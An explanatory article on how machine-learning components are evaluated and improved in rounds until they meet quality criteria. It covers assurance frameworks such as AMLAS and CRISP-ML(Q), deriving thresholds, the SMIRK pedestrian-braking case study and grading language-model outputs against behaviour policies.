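# Testing and hardening machine-learning models until they meet quality criteria

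## Why a learned component is tested and improved in rounds

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect labelled pictures instead of writing down what each animal looks like. They then run a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function (its parameters) until the function labels as many of those pictures as possible correctly. The finished function is called a model. Engineers train such models to find pedestrians in camera images or to sort retinal scans by urgency. They train the large language model behind a chatbot by the same kind of process, using text instead of pictures.

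A machine-learning model is usually one part of a larger system that may also include cameras, screens, brakes and ordinary code. The learned component is the part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Because nobody wrote that behaviour line by line to a specification, developers cannot check it that way. Instead, they test the component on cases with known answers, change something where it fails, and test it again until the results reach levels set beforehand.

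### Why reading the parameters is not enough

Suppose a ticket machine should give a discount to passengers aged 65 or over, but it charges a 65-year-old full price. The programmer finds that the code checks for "over 65" instead of "65 or over" and corrects it. She can tell from the code, before running anything, that the correction changes the fare only for 65-year-olds.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog. There is no faulty line of code to find, because the label depends on a great many parameters acting together, and nobody knows what any one of them means.

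In *Mixed Signals* (2026), several language models received the weights (most of the parameters) of networks for brain and heart recordings and had to name the task each network had learned. The best score was 0.33, but the same language model scored 0.29 on control networks that had never learned any task, so it was guessing. Another usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then named that dataset's best-known task regardless of the weights. None of the language models could improve a network that already worked well, but they did much better with faults that the experimenters had planted, which they repaired.

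A network's parameters do contain some information about its behavior. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which models predicted a network's accuracy from its weights alone and simple classifiers found planted triggers without running the network. But an accuracy prediction does not show that a network will be right about a particular kind of patient.

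Mathematical proof works better for narrow questions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a collision-avoidance neural network for unmanned aircraft that engineers checked with automated proof tools to rule out inconsistent alerts. It also points out that some proofs are of little use to users. A proof that one image keeps its label under any change in pixel values below 0.06 hardly helps someone who wants to know how the network performs in rain. To answer questions like that, engineers have to watch the component work.

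### Evaluation, criteria and two senses of hardening

Evaluation means running the component on chosen cases and measuring how well it does against a quality criterion. A quality criterion is a measurable property that the component must have, stated with its metric and the conditions of measurement. The acceptance threshold is the value that the metric must reach. For example, Hawkins and colleagues describe a component that must identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Accuracy at this task is the criterion, and 0.93 is the threshold. Deriving such a figure from a requirement like "do not run anyone over" is a separate problem.

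Hardening, in the broad sense, is any change made between evaluations to the model, its training data or its immediate protections (such as an input filter) that removes failures. Security specialists use the word more narrowly. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of countermeasures. The ATLAS entry "Predictive AI Model Hardening" covers designing and training a model to keep its intended performance on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail. The entry does not cover glare, rain or worn-out sensors, because no adversary causes them.

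ATLAS does cover the broader activity, but files it under "alignment", where MITRE recommends systematic retraining on observed failures for models that generate text or images. A development team needs the broad sense of "hardening", which includes resistance to attack as one kind among several, because a pedestrian detector that misses people in low sun has to improve whether or not anybody is attacking it.

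### The loop

Written as an algorithm, the procedure looks like this:

1. State the quality criteria, the acceptance thresholds and the operating domain, that is, the conditions in which the component has to work.
2. Gather data and divide them into development data, internal test data and verification data.
3. Train one or more candidate models on the development data.
4. Test every candidate on the internal test data.
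5. If no candidate reaches all the thresholds, diagnose: sort the failures and look for what they have in common. Then change the model, the data or (with good reason) the criteria, go back to the step concerned, and test again. Or stop the project.
6. If one or more candidates pass, choose one.
7. Have people outside the development team test the chosen model on the verification data. If it fails, go to the diagnosis in step 5. If it passes, hand it on for integration into the system.

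Hawkins and colleagues give an example of this diagnosis in which an image model's accuracy on the internal test data is lower than its developers expected. The developers go through the misclassified images and find that the model gets pictures with bright sunlight wrong more often than the rest. This suggests that the problem is in the data, so they go back and collect more sunlit images.

Other patterns suggest a problem with the modelling. If a model does well on the development data and badly on all other data, it may be overfitting, which means it has learned chance features of its examples. The developers can then stop training earlier, or add a penalty for complexity so that training favours a simpler model.

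Sometimes the requirement is wrong, so Hawkins and colleagues also allow a return to the requirements stage. This return calls for the most caution, because a team could lower the threshold to whatever its model happened to reach without improving anything. The reason for changing a requirement therefore has to come from the needs of the system, not from the test score.

In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) write that if a model misses its success criteria, the team can either go back to modelling or data preparation, or stop the project. They also recommend stopping some projects before any training, when a feasibility check finds too few samples.

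A test can also be inconclusive. Suppose a network that predicts a car's stopping distance is tested at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and it behaves safely at all but three separate points. These results don't show whether the network is also unsafe around those points, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding verification data near each one.

### Why one round is seldom enough

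The ticket machine needed only one correction because the programmer could find the cause of the fault by reading the code. Developers of a learned component cannot do this. They know which images failed but not which parameters to change, and they can change the parameters only indirectly, through the data, the type of model and the settings of the training algorithm. Collecting more sunlit images is therefore a well-founded guess about the cause, which they can check only by training and testing again. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a development log that records each decision and its effect, partly so that developers can make a better guess next time.

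Fixing one fault in a model can also introduce others. Retraining may change a large share of the parameters at once, so the model's answers can change on cases unrelated to the original fault. Edits to ordinary code can have side effects too, which is why programmers rerun old tests, but they can usually trace which parts of a program depend on the line they edited. MITRE warns that fine-tuning a generative model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) can remove alignment that the model learned earlier, and advises a comprehensive plan for testing the updated model.

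A repair can also be too narrow. Developers can add a failing case to the training data and obtain a model that gets that case right, but Hawkins and colleagues note that this does not make the model robust to the wider class of failures the case came from. For example, a detector retrained to detect one child in a yellow raincoat may still miss other children in raincoats.

Developers can produce many models to choose from by varying the training settings or just the random starting point. Studer and colleagues recommend training with several random seeds and reporting the average and the spread, and they call reporting only the best run a "common but dubious practice". A wide spread casts doubt on the robustness of the method.

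The thresholds are also not always enough to choose between candidates. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five models that sort objects into ten classes. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for every class, and each does better than the others on at least one class. Which model is best depends on how serious a mistake in each class would be, so the best model for a country road may not be the best for a city street.

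Early rounds also help teams learn what they didn't know about the task when they began. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats assurance as a series of assessments and improvements. It notes that early assessments are often exploratory and may reveal hazards or inform the design well before anyone uses them to accept or reject a model.

The rounds of testing and improvement aim for a quality threshold because a team should not expect to reach zero errors, however many rounds it runs. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson consider it typically unreasonable to expect learned models to be as reliable as traditional hardware or software components. They conclude that the surrounding system must be able to tolerate an occasional wrong output.

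### From CRISP-DM to AMLAS

In late 1996 people at Daimler-Benz, the software company SPSS and the computer company NCR began planning a common procedure for data mining, the search for patterns in stored data. They won European Commission funding and tried the procedure on live projects at Mercedes-Benz and the insurer OHRA. The resulting guide, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. In the modelling phase, teams design the test before they build the model. The order is an idealisation, and the guide says teams should expect to "repeatedly backtrack to previous tasks". According to Data Science PM's *What is CRISP DM?*, many people nevertheless took it for a rigid one-way process, partly because it requires so many reports.

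*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) covers components whose errors can injure people. It divides the lifecycle into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. The data-management stage produces the verification data independently of the training data. If the model's error on these unseen cases violates a criterion, work returns to data management or model learning.

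In a paper submitted in March 2021, Studer and colleagues proposed CRISP-ML(Q) to fill two gaps in CRISP-DM, which did not cover models that make decisions in service over a long period and need monitoring, and offered no guidance on quality assurance. CRISP-ML(Q) adds a phase for monitoring and maintenance, and in every phase it requires the team to identify what could go wrong and choose a method to counter it. They state that the process is not designed for safety-critical systems.

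AMLAS, published in February 2021, begins with the hazards of the whole system and derives the component's requirements from them. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, backed by evidence, that goes into the component's safety case. It focuses mainly on learning from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to components that learn by trial and error, and keeps the return to earlier stages after a failed verification. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the draft aviation standard ED-324 requires engineers to verify the trained model and then verify that the version built into the aircraft reproduces it.

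These schemes agree on the loop, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may look because some of them are related. CRISP-ML(Q) extends CRISP-DM, and AMLAS shares two authors with the 2019 survey. Support for CRISP-DM and CRISP-ML(Q) comes largely from practitioners' experience, which is a respectable basis but does not measure how much following either scheme improves projects.

### Three sets of data and who may see them

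The loop depends on keeping some cases away from some people. Hawkins and colleagues divide the data as follows.

| Data set | What it is for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Training and tuning the candidate models | The developers, freely |
| Internal test data | Judging each candidate and choosing among them | The developers, for testing only; no candidate may learn from it |
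| Verification data | An independent check of the chosen model | The people who verify, never the developers |

The word "validation" means different things in different fields. Machine-learning practitioners usually split the development data again, into a training set and a "validation" set, and use the word for frequent checks during training to adjust the algorithm. Software engineers, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A claim that someone has "validated" a model can therefore refer to either the least independent check in the process or a fully independent one.

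The verification data is kept secret because developers who can see it are likely to find ways around those particular samples without fixing the general weakness. Studer and colleagues similarly advise keeping a separate test set for the final evaluation only, never shipping it to any partner, and having different teams collect the training and test data. How far the separation should go depends on the stakes. Hawkins and colleagues say it can mean using data from different hospitals, a separate team of engineers, or a separate organisation.

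There is less agreement on what the hidden set should contain. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect it to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Their example is a scene with fog, rain, ice on the road, headlights on high beam and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. That combination lies within the operating domain but will hardly ever appear in ordinary driving data. Studer and colleagues ask for a test set that covers the whole range of inputs. A demanding project may well need both kinds of set, because the failure rate on deliberately hard cases does not estimate the failure rate in daily use, and a good score on everyday traffic is weak evidence that the model can handle fog and ice.

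Even when the verification data is kept hidden, developers learn from a failed verification at least that the model failed. If they reuse the same data often enough, they end up tuning the model to cases they have never seen.

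## From intended purpose to measurable quality criteria

The loop starts with quality criteria, and somebody has to derive them from what the whole system is for. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of such a derivation for a self-driving car that must not hit people at a crossing:

1. Safety engineers start from the hazard, work out how each part of the car could contribute to it, and give each part its own requirement. The object-detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away.
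2. Developers decide what "identify" means for a model that draws rectangles (bounding boxes) on camera images. A box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.
3. They add performance requirements with figures. The component must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position in each frame and detect any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
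4. They add robustness requirements. The component must perform as required throughout a defined range of lighting conditions and whatever the person's pose.

The requirement in step 1 doesn't mention machine learning, and how strict it has to be depends on the rest of the system. If a second, conventional sensor also detects pedestrians, the requirement on the learned component can be less strict. In cancer screening, the strictness depends on whether a clinician checks each result independently.

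### The semantic gap

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements engineers use to build and test it. Developers of avionics or infusion pumps face a similar problem, but the gap is wider for a learned component because it takes over perception and judgement that nobody had to specify for a human driver.

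The crossing example shows some of what is lost. Step 3 is in pixels, but the danger to the pedestrian depends on distances in metres. If a camera's picture is 752 pixels wide and spans 45 degrees, 5 pixels cover about 5.5 centimetres at 10 metres and about 44 centimetres at 80 metres. A per-frame accuracy of 0.93 doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or all involve the same person. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

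Hawkins and colleagues add that a tester generally can't measure a model's risk or safety, only things like the number of correct detections in a test set, and has to argue separately that these measurements bear on safety. Some of that argument was unnecessary when people made the decisions. Society accepts rather vague standards of tolerable risk for driving or medicine because a qualified driver or doctor interprets them case by case. When a component makes the decision, its designers have to interpret the standards in advance.

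Treating the training data as the specification is convenient for common cases, but accidents are rare and the data may contain hardly any examples of them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want written requirements, checked in two ways before anyone relies on them. Domain experts can review the requirements, and engineers can simulate a system whose component meets them exactly to see whether the whole system behaves safely. For instance, simulating a detector that misses 7% of frames would show whether the car still stops in time.

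### A 3% failure rate and 97% accuracy

Translating a requirement into a criterion for a model can go wrong even when the requirement is already a number. Studer and colleagues imagine a factory that wants a model to outperform a manual quality check whose failure rate is 3%. The business criterion is "failure rate less than 3%", which becomes "accuracy greater 97%" for the model. This works if a "failure" is any wrong decision about a part. But the main reason to inspect parts is to catch the defective ones, and when defects are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model catches them.

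Suppose that 300 of 10,000 parts are defective and the factory can choose among three models:

| Model | Defective parts caught (of 300) | Good parts rejected (of 9,700) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every part | 0 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Moderately strict | 270 | 200 | 97.7% |
| Very strict | 290 | 485 | 95.1% |

The model that passes every part does no inspection, yet it scores exactly 97%. If 2.9% of the parts were defective instead of 3%, it would meet the criterion. The very strict model fails the criterion even though it lets only 10 defective parts through.

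*Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report from the European standards body ETSI, warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than another. It lists several measures that distinguish false positives from false negatives. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds (here, the share of defective parts it catches). Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are right. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the model classifies as negative.

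The factory could require a recall of at least 95% and let the model reject at most 5% of good parts. The very strict model would then pass and the other two would fail. The right figures depend on what a missed defect and a scrapped good part cost. Studer and colleagues mention that data scientists might go on to optimise the true-positive rate (another name for recall), but they leave it out of the minimum criterion, which decides acceptance. They also recommend an economic criterion, such as the cost saved per part. That would probably expose the model that passes every part, but only if the calculation includes the cost of missed defects.

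### Three lists of properties

A quality model can help a team decide what to measure besides accuracy. It is a list of properties with agreed definitions, which the team can go through before writing its own criteria.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published such a list for AI systems as standard 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It extends their general quality model for software, ISO/IEC 25010, with additions that include robustness, transparency, user controllability and functional adaptability, meaning how well a system learns from data or from the results of earlier actions. It also modifies the definition of functional correctness. The reason, as quoted by the software-architecture project arc42, is that systems that use machine learning do not usually give correct results in all circumstances.

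The ETSI report begins by criticising this standard for naming quality criteria without explaining how to detect or reduce what damages them. The report lists seven criteria of its own, and its annexes describe causes of problems and countermeasures. Two of the criteria, model relevance (whether the model suits its task and setting) and explainability, must be judged by people who understand the model and its use. Testers can measure the others more directly.

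Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*. They argue that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes properties of the learned component with properties of the whole system, which a model developer can't test. Their example is co-existence, which means that a product works well while sharing resources with other products and doesn't harm them. No one can test that on a model alone. ISO/IEC (2024) nevertheless list co-existence as something to evaluate in specification 25058, a guide to evaluating AI systems. This is reasonable for a whole system, but it doesn't help a contractor who delivers only the model.

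To build a list of properties for components, Lewis and colleagues collected 163 from three standards and two earlier studies and merged them into 80 groups. Four of the researchers then judged whether each group could be tested on the component, was a system property that placed demands on the component, or belonged to the system alone. The final list has 30 properties in seven categories. It omits co-existence but keeps two demands that co-existence can place on a component, limits on response time and resource use.

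| What a team may want to know | ISO/IEC 25059 | ETSI | Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the outputs right? | Functional correctness | Correctness | Functional correctness |
| Do they stay right in difficult conditions? | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness, resilience |
| Does the model treat groups of people fairly? | Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Avoidance of unwanted bias | Fairness, inclusivity |
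| Can people understand it? | Transparency | Explainability | Explainability, interpretability |
| Can people step in? | User controllability, intervenability | No separate criterion | No separate property |
| Is it fast and small enough? | Performance efficiency | No separate criterion | Time behaviour, resource utilization |
| Does it resist misuse? | Security | Information security, safeguards against exploitation | Resistance, privacy |

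The objection is good, but the border between component and system is less sharp than it implies. When the four researchers first sorted the properties separately, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The finished list also includes "health and safety risk consideration", a component's ability to mitigate the risk its results pose to users' health and safety. It is hard to see how anyone could test that on a component alone, and Hawkins and colleagues deny that risk is generally measurable on a model.

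Lewis and colleagues asked 22 invited practitioners an open question about which properties they test or ought to test. About 19% of the 128 answers concerned accuracy and similar measures of prediction, and most other properties came up only once or twice. All 22 agreed that considering more properties finds problems earlier, but this is weak evidence for the list because the sample was small and the question was leading. The open answers do suggest that teams often test little beyond prediction quality.

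The researchers have built the list into MLTE, an open-source process and tool for testing learned components. Developers use it to work out with the system's owners which properties matter, then look up reusable test code in a catalogue arranged under the same headings. The catalogue has at least one example for every property. Somebody still has to supply the metric, conditions and threshold that turn a property such as robustness into a quality criterion.

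### Slices and robustness

If a slice makes up 0.5% of the test data, a model can get every case in it wrong and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. Studer and colleagues therefore recommend analysing performance slice by slice. A team has to choose the slices from what it knows about the task, because it can't tell from the data that patients from one hospital or pedestrians half out of view are worth counting separately.

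Robustness needs its own criteria because a test set may contain few difficult inputs, or none. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for them along three dimensions:

- variation within the domain, such as differences between patients of different ethnicity
- outside influences, such as weather or the limits of a sensor
- the known ways in which the equipment fails

ETSI suggests measuring robustness by repeating the correctness test under a disturbance and checking that the score stays within a tolerance. A usable robustness criterion therefore specifies the disturbance, its strength, and the largest acceptable drop in the score. For example, recall might be allowed to fall by at most two percentage points when a stated amount of noise is added to the image. If the criterion is only "The model shall be robust to noise", the tester has to decide these details.

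### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from hazards to test results and published the code, data and safety argument. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operating domain is deliberately easy, with country roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

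In the braking system that Borg and colleagues describe, a radar detects objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the relevant part of the image to check whether it resembles the training data. If the reconstruction is poor, the system treats the object as unfamiliar, rejects the detection and does not brake. Borg and colleagues call this check, together with some simple rules, a safety cage.

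The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, who would very likely die, although the driver can still brake. Or it could brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. Making the detector report pedestrians more readily reduces misses but increases ghost braking.

From the hazards came six performance requirements. For pedestrians on or near the road, the component had to:

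- identify them with 93% accuracy within 80 metres
- miss no more than 7% within 50 metres
- produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five consecutive frames, in 99% of such sequences within 80 metres
- place the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position
- process at least 10 images a second

Four robustness requirements had no numerical targets. The component had to perform in every situation within the operating domain and identify pedestrians regardless of their pose, size or appearance.

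The 93% came from AMLAS, where it is an example of what a requirement may look like, credited to an earlier publication. Nobody derived it from SMIRK's hazards. Borg and colleagues did check that it was suitable, in a feasibility analysis and later in tests of the whole system. The four-second limit also came from earlier work, but for that one they calculated braking distances at different speeds. (At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range.)

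The simulator provided eight human figures and five plain shapes to stand in for other objects. The developers trained the model on three of the figures and the cylinder. They used two other figures, along with the sphere and the cone, for the internal test, and kept the businesswoman, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid for verification. Engineers from another company, who had not helped to develop the model, ran the verification on 208,884 images.

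| Requirement | Limit | Internal test: model alone | Internal test: with safety cage | Verification: model alone | Verification: with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
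| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also met the other two requirements easily. Its largest position error was under 13 centimetres, and its slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

The component with the cage met every limit on the internal test data, but neither version met all of them on the verification data. The model alone produced too many false positives. The cage removed those but also rejected real pedestrians, and 2.3% of sequences then broke the five-frame rule. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the component meets all its requirements, because in their results tables they apply a limit of 3% to this rule instead of the 1% that follows from the requirement as written.

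The metrics have lost some of the original meaning. "Accuracy" is defined as the number of correctly detected pedestrians divided by the number of all images, including those without pedestrians. A perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.3% on the verification data, and if more than 7% of the images had contained no pedestrian, no detector could have passed.

False positives have a similar problem. Testers counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area, so a real pedestrian with a badly drawn box became a false positive. All 13 false positives that remained after the cage in the internal test were of this kind, and braking would have been right for any of them. The 0.42% rate for the model alone, however, understates the risk of needless braking, because most of the images showed a pedestrian. About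 4,100 images within 80 metres had no pedestrian, and the model falsely reported a pedestrian in roughly a tenth of them.

In the verification data, the slice for men contained only the construction worker. The model missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images without the cage and in 2,600 with it. For the businesswoman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The worker accounts for more than four in five of all misses within 80 metres. He probably looked unfamiliar to the autoencoder because none of the three figures in the development data wore work clothes. His miss rate of 3.8% is still below the 7% limit, but it hardly fits a requirement to identify people regardless of appearance. Because the slice contains only one man in one outfit, the results do not establish that the component is worse at detecting men.

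Pedestrians partly outside the picture made up about 0.5% of the verification images. With the cage, the component missed 22% of them, so it would have failed if Borg and colleagues had applied the 7% limit to this slice. They record the weakness in a log of known errors and describe it as expected, because partly hidden people are a familiar difficulty for object detection.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian and 13 with plain shapes. SMIRK never braked for the shapes. It detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame and braked every time, but two encounters still ended in collisions, which shows that perfect detection does not guarantee that nobody is hit. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so braking barely reduced the speed before impact.

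### Testing the requirements against each other

SMIRK's requirements overlap, which makes it possible to check whether they are consistent. Take the 7% limit on misses and the five-frame rule. If every frame were an independent draw with a 7% chance of a miss, the chance of two or more misses in five frames would be

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042.

A component that missed as many frames as it was allowed to would therefore break the five-frame rule in about 4% of sequences, while the rule permits only 1%. To meet the rule, it could miss only about 3.3% of frames. On this assumption, the five-frame rule is the stricter of the two, and a model designed to miss just under 7% of frames would fail it.

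Real frames are not independent. SMIRK's camera takes ten frames a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and whatever made the model miss a pedestrian in one is usually still there in the next. For example, a person walking into view is partly outside the picture for several frames. The safety cage adds to this dependence because once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of what later frames contain.

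The verification results fit this explanation. With the cage, the component missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, the component would have broken the five-frame rule in about 0.4% of sequences, but it did so in 2.3%. The model alone broke the rule about 70 times as often as independence would predict.

Clustering doesn't always make a given miss rate worse, though. With a 7% miss rate, no sequence would break the rule if the misses were always at least five frames apart. In the worst arrangement, 17.5% of sequences would break it, because each miss falls in five overlapping sequences and two misses in a sequence are enough to break the rule. So neither requirement can replace the other, and testers need continuous video to check the five-frame rule, however many separate images they have.

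The 80-metre limit of 93% detected and the 50-metre limit of 7% missed allow the same miss rate, but both are needed. In the verification data, about 57% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres were also within 50 metres. With only the 80-metre limit, the component could detect everyone farther away and miss 12% of the people within 50 metres. The 50-metre limit prevents this, and is in effect a criterion for a slice of the data.

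### Written policies for language models

A question to a language model usually has many acceptable answers, so developers cannot check the model against a single correct label, as they can with a pedestrian detector. Instead, they write a behaviour policy, which describes how the model should respond to different kinds of request. To turn a rule in the policy into a criterion, they collect prompts to which the rule applies, run the model on them, and have graders mark whether each answer complies. The graders may be people or another language model given the rule and instructions for applying it. A criterion might be that at least 99% of the answers to a stated set of prompts comply with the rule, according to a stated grader.

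Much of the earlier discussion also applies to language models. Practitioners surveyed by Lewis and colleagues thought that about 70% of the properties they had named applied to both language models and older kinds of model. They considered a few properties, including coherence and confabulation (made-up statements), more relevant to language models. A rule against harmful answers also needs a limit on over-refusal, much as the limit on missed pedestrians needs one on ghost braking, because a model that refuses everything would never break the rule.

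The main new difficulty is grading answers accurately. Several practitioners in the survey named the lack of a reliable right answer as a challenge, especially for language models. Suppose 1% of a model's answers break a rule, and the grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. More than two thirds of the flagged answers will not break the rule. The measured violation rate will be 2.9%, so a model that meets a 1% limit would fail the test because of the grader's errors.

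A model's measured error rate depends on how the reference labels were made, even when experts make them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first set the labels by majority vote. When the same specialists instead settled their disagreements by adjudication, the same model made 30% fewer errors against the new labels. For a language model, the criterion should therefore specify the grader, its instructions, and how often it agrees with careful human judgement. If a team changes the grader between two rounds, it has to regrade the old model's answers before it can tell whether the new model is better.

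## How the acceptable level is chosen

A quality criterion needs a numerical threshold and a reason for choosing it. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% threshold from an example in AMLAS, but teams without such an example need another starting point. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at a system already in use, existing safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting. A team can also consider how much further it could reasonably reduce the risk, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. These approaches can lead to very different thresholds for the same component.

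### Comparison with people and existing systems

The best argument for using current performance as the threshold is that if a component makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the people or equipment it replaces, delaying it to improve it further also does harm. In cancer screening, for example, Hawkins and colleagues would set the true and false positive rates based on what human experts achieve at the same task.

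Current performance can be hard to establish. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and it often causes no symptoms until late. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. It also reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. If half the patients attend, and ophthalmologists find 73% of the cases among them, current practice finds only about 37% of all cases (assuming that patients who stay away are just as likely to have retinopathy).

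The human baseline could be from 33% to 73% for patients who see an ophthalmologist, and it is zero for those who don't. The right baseline depends on which patients the component will serve. A system that replaces an ophthalmologist's examination should be at least as good as the ophthalmologist, but a system in a family doctor's office may mostly be used for patients whom nobody would otherwise have examined.

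A model that reads eye images well on average can still repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. Doctors often miss different patients, so a second opinion helps, but two copies of a model give the same answer to the same image. If the model does badly on one kind of eye, it will do so in every clinic. A team can deal with this by treating doctors' performance as a minimum and adding separate limits for important subgroups.

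### An absolute limit on risk

Aviation regulators set limits that do not depend on how well anyone performs today. The worse the effect of a failure, the less often it may happen. For example, a "minor" failure, which slightly reduces safety margins or causes passengers physical discomfort, may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). Such a limit does not carry over the faults of an older system, and engineers can divide it among the parts of an aircraft.

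The main objection is that engineers have good reasons not to apply such limits to software, because a programming error is either there or not, whereas a worn valve fails at random. Pai explains that aviation guidelines for software therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities and prescribe how rigorously developers must work, with more rigour where failure would be worse. Car makers do much the same. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, which defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". The standard lists 83 software methods, such as coding rules and kinds of test, and recommends more of them for riskier functions, but it does not call for developers to measure an error rate.

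Rigorous development methods are a poor substitute for measurement when the component is learned, because many of them need a complete specification or code that people can read. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's methods remain usable when one of these is missing. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, only about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, though nearly all the testing methods do. If people can read the implementation but there is no specification, about half of each group still applies. Developers of learned components therefore have to rely more on tests, and they need a limit to compare the results with.

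A learned component can also have a failure probability. A finished model always gives the same answer to the same input, but which inputs it receives is partly a matter of chance. Pai therefore defines the probability as the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in service.

### From a flight-safety limit to a miss rate

Pai's method turns a limit for an aircraft function into one for a neural network. His example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards an area marked with a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, a network reports for each image whether it sees a sign, and a simple rule combines the reports for 12 consecutive images. The method has six steps:

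1. Rate the failure. Pilots look out for the signs themselves, so the failure of the alert counts as minor. The limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. Give the component its share. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which failures of the parts can cause the whole function to fail. An earlier safety assessment of the same system allowed the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, Pai works with half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 5,000), for each taxi operation.
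3. State the rule for combining images. The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. Calculate the probability of failure. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, this is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
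5. Solve for p. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires at most 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
6. Turn the result into a test metric. On test images that represent the operating domain, the network must have a recall of at least 0.9.

A limit of one failure in 5,000 for the component becomes a limit of one miss in 10 for the network, because a single missed image does no harm. The result depends on the formula. The earlier assessment used a different formula and accepted a miss rate of up to 0.19 with 5 detections required out of 12. For those values, Pai's formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

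The method also assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive intact and that nothing in view could pass for a "No Entry" sign. It covers only scenes in which there really is a sign, so it sets no limit on false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The same formula shows by how much. Suppose that the network also reports a sign in 5% of images that don't contain one:

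| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the limit | Chance of a false confirmation in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 8% | 0.00005% |

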